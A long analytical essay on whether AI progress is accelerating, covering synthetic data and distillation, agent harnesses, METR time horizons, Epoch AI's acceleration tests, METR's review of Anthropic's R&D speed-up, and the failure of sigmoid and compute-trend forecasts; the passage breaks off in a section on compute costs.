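Developers also use models to write new training text. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. For example, a model attempts many maths problems, a program checks the answers, and the developer keeps only the solutions that pass. If the model solves each problem in 20 percent of its attempts, 16 attempts per problem will produce at least one correct solution to about 97 percent of the problems. The next model can learn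 from this nearly complete set of correct solutions, even though most attempts failed. The method is much harder to use for tasks such as legal advice, where no program can reliably check the answer.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model costs less to run and can come close to the larger one on the tasks it has copied. SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. Rivals can also distil a model by collecting its answers through its public interface. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this without permission.

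In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of text. He thinks developers have mainly widened and improved what the models learn from, and that RL is another way to do this because it uses compute to produce good examples. Companies also pay hundreds of experts in each field to write sample solutions and marking schemes, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that rivals can copy data, but not training tricks, through a public interface, so such a short gap suggests that data matters more.

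The gap is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because training tricks spread too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following closely includes reading blog posts, reusing methods that American companies have already proven, hiring people who know those methods, and espionage. Nobody has worked out how much of that benefit comes from distilled data.

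Distillation also helps the leading companies less than those behind them. A company that copies answers needs a better model to copy from, so if the leaders stopped improving, their followers would soon have nothing new to copy.

### The software around a model

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers run it inside a program called a harness. The model writes a command, such as a web search or code to run. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples, and explains that such programs break large projects into tasks a model can handle.

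Running code gives exact results where a model might miscalculate, and a search supplies facts missing from its training text. Checking may help most on long tasks, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes only 12 percent of 20-step tasks. If automatic tests catch two-thirds of the same model's mistakes and it gets one more try at each, it gets 96 percent of the steps right and finishes 44 percent of the tasks, without any change in its pretraining loss.

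Many people online were alarmed when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached sixteen hours on METR's chart of time horizons. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus replied that the chart doesn't show how the improvement came about, and that much of it probably came from code interpreters, automatic verification and harnesses "rather than from model scaling per se". These tools are symbolic, meaning they follow explicit rules instead of learned statistical patterns, and Marcus has long argued that AI needs both. He expects the approach to work best in coding and maths, where a program can verify the answer, and to help less with open-ended work.

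OpenAI's Pachocki takes nearly the opposite view: he thinks other techniques mostly make use of what pretraining has produced. The loss figures partly support him, because a model predicts the test text without any tools. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's base models had a loss of 0.279 from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet and 0.250 at Mythos Preview. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss also fell much faster from early 2026. The models themselves improved, so better tools can't be the whole explanation.

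This doesn't refute Marcus's narrower point about scaling. A base model can improve through better data and methods as well as size, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less compute than outsiders assumed. Marcus seems right that larger training runs explain less of the recent progress than people think, but he credits symbolic tools too much and better training too little.

One of Marcus's readers suggested that progress from tools will level off once models have learned to use search and code well, and that the model's own reasoning will then be the limit again. This is plausible for any fixed set of tools, but a stronger model can use the same tools better, because using them well requires deciding what to search for and understanding why a test failed. METR could separate the two effects by running an old and a new model on the same tasks, each with both an old and a new harness.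 If the new model did much better even with the old harness, most of the gain would come from the model. If the new harness helped only the new model, the gain couldn't be divided between model and tools, because it would depend on having both.

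## Did overall AI progress slow down?

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, and OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between them. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's extra size, nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If pretraining loss alone had set the pace, the scores of finished models would have stalled too. Instead they kept rising, both on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and on METR's 50% time horizon:

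| Model | Date | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |
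| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November 2026 | 174 | – |

Epoch AI calculated that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate of about 8. It rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 a year. By then, Anthropic and Google were level with OpenAI or close behind. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 166. In November, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

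METR's time horizons also grew faster than before. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and got a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 (sevenfold growth a year) and 89 days for the period since 2024 (seventeenfold). The estimate therefore depends heavily on where the trend starts.

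In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling. The horizon had doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction barely changes the trend.

A bigger problem is that METR had too few hard tasks. The longest took people about 30 hours, and few were that long. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the estimated task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent depends on a handful of results or is longer than any task METR has. METR therefore considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so its old chart can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after Mythos Preview.

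*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of measurements that METR published in November, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

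### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and doesn't count as acceleration.

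Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to only the early models and measured the error over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this until it had used all the data. It also checked whether leaving out a few results would change which curve predicted best, and whether preparing the data differently would change the conclusions. One version filled in values between releases, because companies that release models more often can appear to be improving faster.

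On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Epoch AI designed the eight curves to detect acceleration, so most of them could not have represented a slowdown, but the pair of lines could have shown slower progress among reasoning models if it had occurred.

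Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test can't show whether progress sped up once and then held a steady pace or kept accelerating. It also can't isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning (RL), more inference compute and long chains of reasoning within the same few months.

The forum commenter Matheus Popst thinks the acceleration may be temporary. He estimates that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help, so automated research can't have started the acceleration. He suggests that companies were scaling up methods that started from a very low base but are expensive to keep scaling. This fits RL, which was cheap to scale up at first. If he is right, the faster line should bend downwards as RL spending catches up with pretraining. The ECI scores up to November 2026 don't show this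 yet.

The exception is WeirdML, where one straight line for all models predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. WeirdML also consists of programming tasks scored by a computer, so easy scoring alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. Much of the speed-up on the other measures may come from models learning to work through many attempts, use tools and fix their mistakes. That is real progress for a customer who lets the model do all this, but it may add little when the model has only a few tries.

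WeirdML provides limited evidence because it includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of slope reliably. Running the same models with more attempts and a set of tools would test the explanation directly. Even on WeirdML, models kept improving at a steady rate.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether its models were improving faster and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staffing data and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees on a list of topics that excluded the most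 sensitive ones.

Mowshowitz quotes results showing that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's index, AECI, at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

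The result also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure is probably more relevant to overall progress, which depends on the best systems from any company. If Anthropic doubled its own pace partly by catching up with rivals, the pace of the frontier would increase by less.

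METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic may still have used much more compute every year. But if its compute had quadrupled every year before and after October 2025, the extra compute would have added roughly the same number of points each year, which could not explain why the yearly gain doubled.

METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI assistance would account for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without it, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

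This share is much harder to establish than the acceleration. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that employees using the best internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered them quickly, and faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same factor. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at half of their work and doesn't help with the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The whole job then takes 54 percent of the original time, so they are only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

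Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but called the decision right. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

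Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that the full case is stronger than the public one. That is possible, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. METR is reasonably independent. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Still, anyone who accepts the 80 percent figure is mostly trusting METR's judgement.

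METR also warns that growth during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, could have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

### Released and unreleased models

Anthropic estimated 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. They are all at the recent end of the series, where a few high scores can change the slope greatly.

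Released models alone support a less dramatic account. Mowshowitz, who believes progress is accelerating, admits that they could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the usual rate of progress before and after it. Public ECI scores were also close to their trend for most of 2026. The best score rose at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to the 15 points a year Epoch AI had calculated for the period since April 2024. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is well above that trend, but it is only one model.

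Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that the recent acceleration shows up in the unreleased models. Companies already use these models in their own research, which affects how quickly the next ones arrive. It therefore makes sense to include them when predicting future progress, but not when measuring what the public can use today. The released models give good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, only weak evidence that it sped up again in 2026, and no sign of a slowdown in either year.

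### What a doubling of the time horizon means

METR's method assumes that every doubling of the time people need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and fitted a flexible curve to how difficulty rises with human time.

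The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI model than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian compared their method with a refined version of METR's by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their method scored better on all 12 measures, mostly because it was more accurate for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

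This could have undermined METR's trend, since the horizons of leading models passed through the flat region in 2023 and 2024. But Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's original chart, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute its exponential growth. So the chart seems to record steadily rising ability well, but the minutes on its vertical axis are misleading for some of the earlier models. Read this way, it is more like the ECI and loses some of the advantage of a unit everybody understands.

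Their data also clarify what a 50 percent success rate means. If a model's repeated attempts at a task were independent, METR's method would predict that they all succeed or all fail about 60 percent of the time. This actually happens 83 percent of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually succeeds consistently on some two-hour tasks and fails consistently on others, so giving it another attempt helps less than a 50 percent success rate suggests.

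METR's new suite has the same problem with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising evenly with human time beyond the range they studied. If 50-hour tasks turn out to be barely harder than 20-hour ones, horizons will jump without much improvement in the models, but if they are much harder, horizons could stall while the models keep getting better. Human times are also uncertain, because METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the existing tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

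### Tasks without an answer key

Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately trained their models for these subjects, where a program can check the answers and RL works well. Models have also improved quickly in some other areas. Mantell and Stewart report that by October 2026, the best models won more than nine in ten games of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, at its basic difficulty. Half a year earlier, models had struggled to win at all. As in programming and mathematics, however, a computer can check the result.

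METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including making graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate its jobs. These results show that current models are weak at such work, but not how fast they are improving. Researchers would need to give the same tasks to older and newer models to measure that.

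OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varies by type of work, with rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

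Naam's case that extrapolated horizons overstate practical ability relies partly on OpenAI's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that its agents complete four times out of five. Its growth from June to October fell well short of the extrapolations. His conclusion seems to conflict with OpenAI's rising success rates, but both can be right. A rough calculation shows how. It draws a curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month and extends it to shorter tasks:

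| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50 percent horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changes. In October, success rates fell less steeply as tasks got longer, so the agents had improved most on long tasks that they still often failed. The exact minutes are unreliable, because two points determine each curve and the 80 percent horizons lie far outside the data. But the calculation shows that progress can be fast at one level of reliability and slow at another.

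Naam also seems right about the level of the time horizon. The implied horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks is 2.2 hours, about a seventh of what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's test suite more than half a year earlier. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, since researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve. That would also make the success rates understate their improvement.

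## Can a series of flattening curves add up to steady growth?

OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat for years and single RL runs level off quickly, yet overall progress did not slow. A common explanation is that progress consists of successive S-curves. Each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, but another starts improving quickly before the old one is exhausted, so the total keeps rising. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) describes the long-run record of other technologies similarly, as noisy exponentials whose short segments look like S-curves.

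### An example with three methods

Suppose the best AI systems start with a 50% time horizon of one minute. Three methods, A, B and C, can each double the horizon four times, which multiplies it by 16. The doublings from each method follow a sigmoid over time, with midpoints in years 2, 4 and 6. After *t* years, the horizon in minutes is

$$h(t) = 2^{d(t)}, \qquad d(t) = \frac{4}{1+e^{-2(t-2)}} + \frac{4}{1+e^{-2(t-4)}} + \frac{4}{1+e^{-2(t-6)}}$$

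| Year | Doublings from A | Doublings from B | Doublings from C | Horizon (minutes) | Horizon without C (minutes) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 64 | 61 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 3.52 | 0.48 | 254 | 183 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.93 | 2.00 | 973 | 243 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 3.99 | 3.52 | 2,923 | 254 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.93 | 3,893 | 256 |

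From year 2 to year 6, the horizon grows 3.8- to 4-fold every year. On a logarithmic chart this would look like a straight line, although no single method contributes steadily. Growth then stops because nothing replaces C.

Without C, the horizon triples between years 4 and 5, grows by a third in the next year and stops at 256 minutes. But in year 4, the horizons with and without C differ by only three minutes, far less than the margin of error of any real measurement, so someone studying the trend then couldn't tell whether C was coming.

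### What steady growth requires

The growth rate depends on how much each method adds and how often a new one arrives. In the example, each method adds four doublings and a new one arrives every two years, so growth averages two doublings a year. METR's doubling time of 131 days means 2.8 doublings a year, so methods of the same size would have to arrive every 17 months. At the 89-day doubling time METR measured for the period since 2024, they would have to arrive every year.

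If C came two years late, the horizon would grow by only about 40 percent a year for two years before speeding up again. If C came on time but added two doublings instead of four, growth would slow earlier and the horizon would stop at 1,024 minutes instead of 4,096.

We have some reason to expect new methods to arrive when they are needed. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, an older essay on cycles in technological progress, suggests that a dominant approach can absorb so much attention and money that people don't explore alternatives until its progress stalls. But it adds that approaches take different lengths of time to level off, so we would expect irregular growth around a trend.

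Very large inventions are probably too rare to keep up the pace by themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post, estimates the wait for the next one with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for cases where one knows nothing about the underlying process. If *a* years have passed since the last such event, the chance of another within the next *r* years is

$$P = \frac{r}{a+r}$$

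The transformer is nine years old. A crude estimate based only on that gap gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important invention within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. Still, steady growth at METR's rates would have to come mostly from smaller advances, such as reasoning training or better data.

Steady growth also requires the methods' gains to combine. In the example they multiply, so C makes the horizon 16 times longer however much A and B have already contributed. But if systems lost track of any task longer than 100 minutes, and none of the three methods fixed this, the horizon would stop growing at 100 minutes and C would add nothing. Methods can also compete for the same resource. Pretraining, RL and inference all use a company's chips, so once each takes a large share, expanding one means cutting another unless the company buys more chips.

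A series of S-curves can end. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of air-speed records, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

### The sigmoid paper of February 2026

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI might already be levelling off. METR had said that a sigmoid fitted to its time horizons would have an inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted their own sigmoid to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025:

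$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here *h* is the horizon in minutes, *d* is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and timing. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

The sigmoid fitted well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes give almost all the weight to the newest models. An error of 10 percent on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, counts about a thousand times as much as the same percentage error on GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

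They also proposed a version of successive S-curves with two components:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Base ability *b* and reasoning ability *r* are both sigmoids over time, and *r* counts only for models that use reasoning. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability levelled off because further scaling had become too expensive, and reasoning training then kept the total growing. Without another breakthrough, that growth would end too.

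Multiplying sigmoids doesn't by itself produce steady exponential growth. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of *k* sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, *f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α). The growth rate of this product is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\sigma(x-i\alpha)\big)$$

Each term is close to 1 well before its inflection point and close to 0 well after it, so the growth rate is roughly the number of inflection points still ahead. With three sigmoids, it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. On a logarithmic chart, the curve bends downwards at every inflection point. The theorem can't reproduce the upward bend in METR's series since 2023 because all its methods grow from the start. The fitted model matches the bend better because its reasoning term starts only with the first reasoning models.

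Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. They called continued exponential growth plausible, but they also claimed, less cautiously, that the data did not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

### Testing the fit

The ceiling of a sigmoid is twice its value at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues don't state their ceiling, but one can estimate it from the models released just before and after the inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the original measurements as 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. As a check, a sigmoid with this ceiling that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173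 minutes gives 134 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's measurement of 138.

METR had already measured one model, Claude Opus 4.5, above this ceiling, at 289 minutes on the same tasks. It published the result in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. The result would not have been conclusive, because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

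The later readings are much higher than the implied ceiling. According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, and Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, or about 3.5 times the ceiling, and Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, or at least 4.7 times the ceiling.

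Part of this difference comes from METR's new task suite. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the tasks. This 55 percent increase was the largest for any model that METR measured on both suites. Raising the ceiling by 55 percent gives about 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours, which is still less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

The confidence intervals matter more. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*, an article on a small news site, gives METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR corrected the estimate to about 12 hours in March. If the lower end of the interval fell in proportion, it would now be about 5 hours, just below the adjusted ceiling, so Opus 4.6 alone doesn't quite rule out the sigmoid. Mythos Preview makes the sigmoid very hard to defend, even though METR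 considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For the sigmoid to hold, METR would have to have overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of more than two and Mythos Preview's by a factor of three.

This sigmoid has therefore failed, along with the claim that the inflection point passed in June 2025. Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids. The criticism of the curve is fair, but it is a little harsh on researchers who had said they weren't making a forecast. AI progress could still plateau, since a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours would fit the same readings.

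The two-part model is still mostly untested. In the model, reasoning ability is at half its ceiling on 6 June 2026 and base ability is above half its ceiling, so the horizon must grow by less than a factor of four after that date, whatever the other parameters. At a doubling time of 131 days, it would exceed this limit in about nine months. METR's old tasks were too short to measure this growth, but its longer tasks might be long enough. The model's account of base ability already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses fell sharply in 2026, long after base ability was supposed to have started levelling off.

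### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve, the most common sigmoid, grows according to

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

where *L* is the ceiling. When *y* is far below *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the same as that of an exponential, *dy*/*dt* = *ky*. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the curve grows only 1 percent more slowly than the exponential.

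METR's measurements aren't precise enough to detect such a small difference. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Growth would have to slow by about 19 percent to push the doubling time from 131 to 161 days, and a logistic curve slows that much only when it reaches 19 percent of its ceiling. By then, fewer than two and a half doublings remain. The slowdown would be detected even later than this, because METR's figure averages over several years and a recent change would take time to affect it.

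The problem also occurs in biology, where researchers know a ceiling exists. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), researchers simulated the growth of spheroids, small balls of cells, and fitted a logistic curve to data from the first five days. They could estimate the growth rate, but could conclude only that the maximum size exceeded the sizes already observed.

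More precise data would not always help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the bracket in the logistic equation with one that stays at exactly 1 until *y* reaches half the ceiling, then falls steadily to 0. Such curves are identical until the one with the lowest ceiling begins to slow, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish them. Assuming that the curve is logistic can give a definite answer, but the precision then comes from the assumption.

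Fitted sigmoids also tend to put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Ge and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since it puts the inflection less than six months before their newest model. Forecasts of real epidemics have had the same problem. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020, using a more sophisticated method, predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

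METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve. When only the early part of the curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". This is a good objection to predicting any particular ceiling, but it doesn't establish that growth is exponential. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the exponential trend is an observed pattern, and the method includes no theory of how long it should last.

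### Could the theory be wrong?

The idea of successive S-curves can explain almost any outcome after the fact. If progress continues, a forecaster can say that a new curve started in time, and if progress stalls, that the next curve is late. The idea is testable only if the forecaster says in advance which source of progress will come next, roughly when, and how much it will add.

A few people have done part of this. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. This prediction names a channel, a cause and a period. ECI scores up to November 2026 show no such slowdown, but the predicted period runs to the end of 2027. If growth stays fast, defenders of the prediction could still argue that another channel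 made up for RL, so they should name the possible channels now.

Transformer argued in October 2025 that pretraining had only paused. That view has held up better so far, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly a few months later. Transformer correctly identified pretraining as a source of further progress, but did not predict how much it would add to the abilities of finished systems.

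By this standard, Ge and colleagues' two-part model is better than the general idea it illustrates. It specifies two channels and a date for each inflection, so later measurements can prove it wrong.

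## Which curve-based forecasts about AI proved wrong, and in which direction?

The best-known extrapolation of training compute was far too high, while most forecasts of what models would be able to do were too low. The main exception among the ability forecasts is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 that predicted faster progress than has occurred so far.

### Training compute

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The chart behind this figure runs from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017 that used 300,000 times as much compute. OpenAI chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, and aimed to estimate each one's compute to within a factor of two or three, an error that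 hardly matters in a 300,000-fold rise.

OpenAI made no firm prediction. It wrote that past trends can't establish how long growth will last, but thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and considered several more years possible. It also called absolute limits "far away", because the hardware for the largest runs cost only millions of dollars and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But at this growth rate the limits were close, since going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, or five years if prices stay constant. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

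By 2020, the largest models were using much less compute than the trend predicted. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) compared the two for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. On the day OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the trendline predicted 20,000 petaFLOPS-days for the largest model (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). GPT-3 had used about 3,600, only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. For the end of 2021, the trendline predicted just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or nearly 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that.

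If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling every 3.4 months for another five years, it would have reached about 10³¹ FLOP by the end of 2026. A forum guess puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is high compared with the company's other models but still less than one ten-thousandth of that figure.

Compute has still grown very fast. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the increase for leading systems at 350 million-fold over 13 years. That averages one doubling every five and a half months, or 4.5-fold growth a year, compared with 11.5-fold on OpenAI's trend. The average includes the fast early years, so recent growth must have been even slower.

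OpenAI's extrapolation assumed that developers could keep increasing their chips and spending at the pace of 2012 to 2017. But they had started from very little. According to OpenAI, most systems from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and the large ones of the next two years used 10 to 100. A laboratory can make that jump only once on an ordinary research budget. Compute for reinforcement learning grew quickly in 2024 and 2025 because it also started from a small base. OpenAI's fitted slope also depended heavily on the AlphaGo systems, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their time.

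### What happened when compute slowed

Lohn and Musser also forecast what the largest model would cost if the trend continued, assuming $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the price of renting Google's chips. The cost would match that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and exceed US GDP by June 2026.

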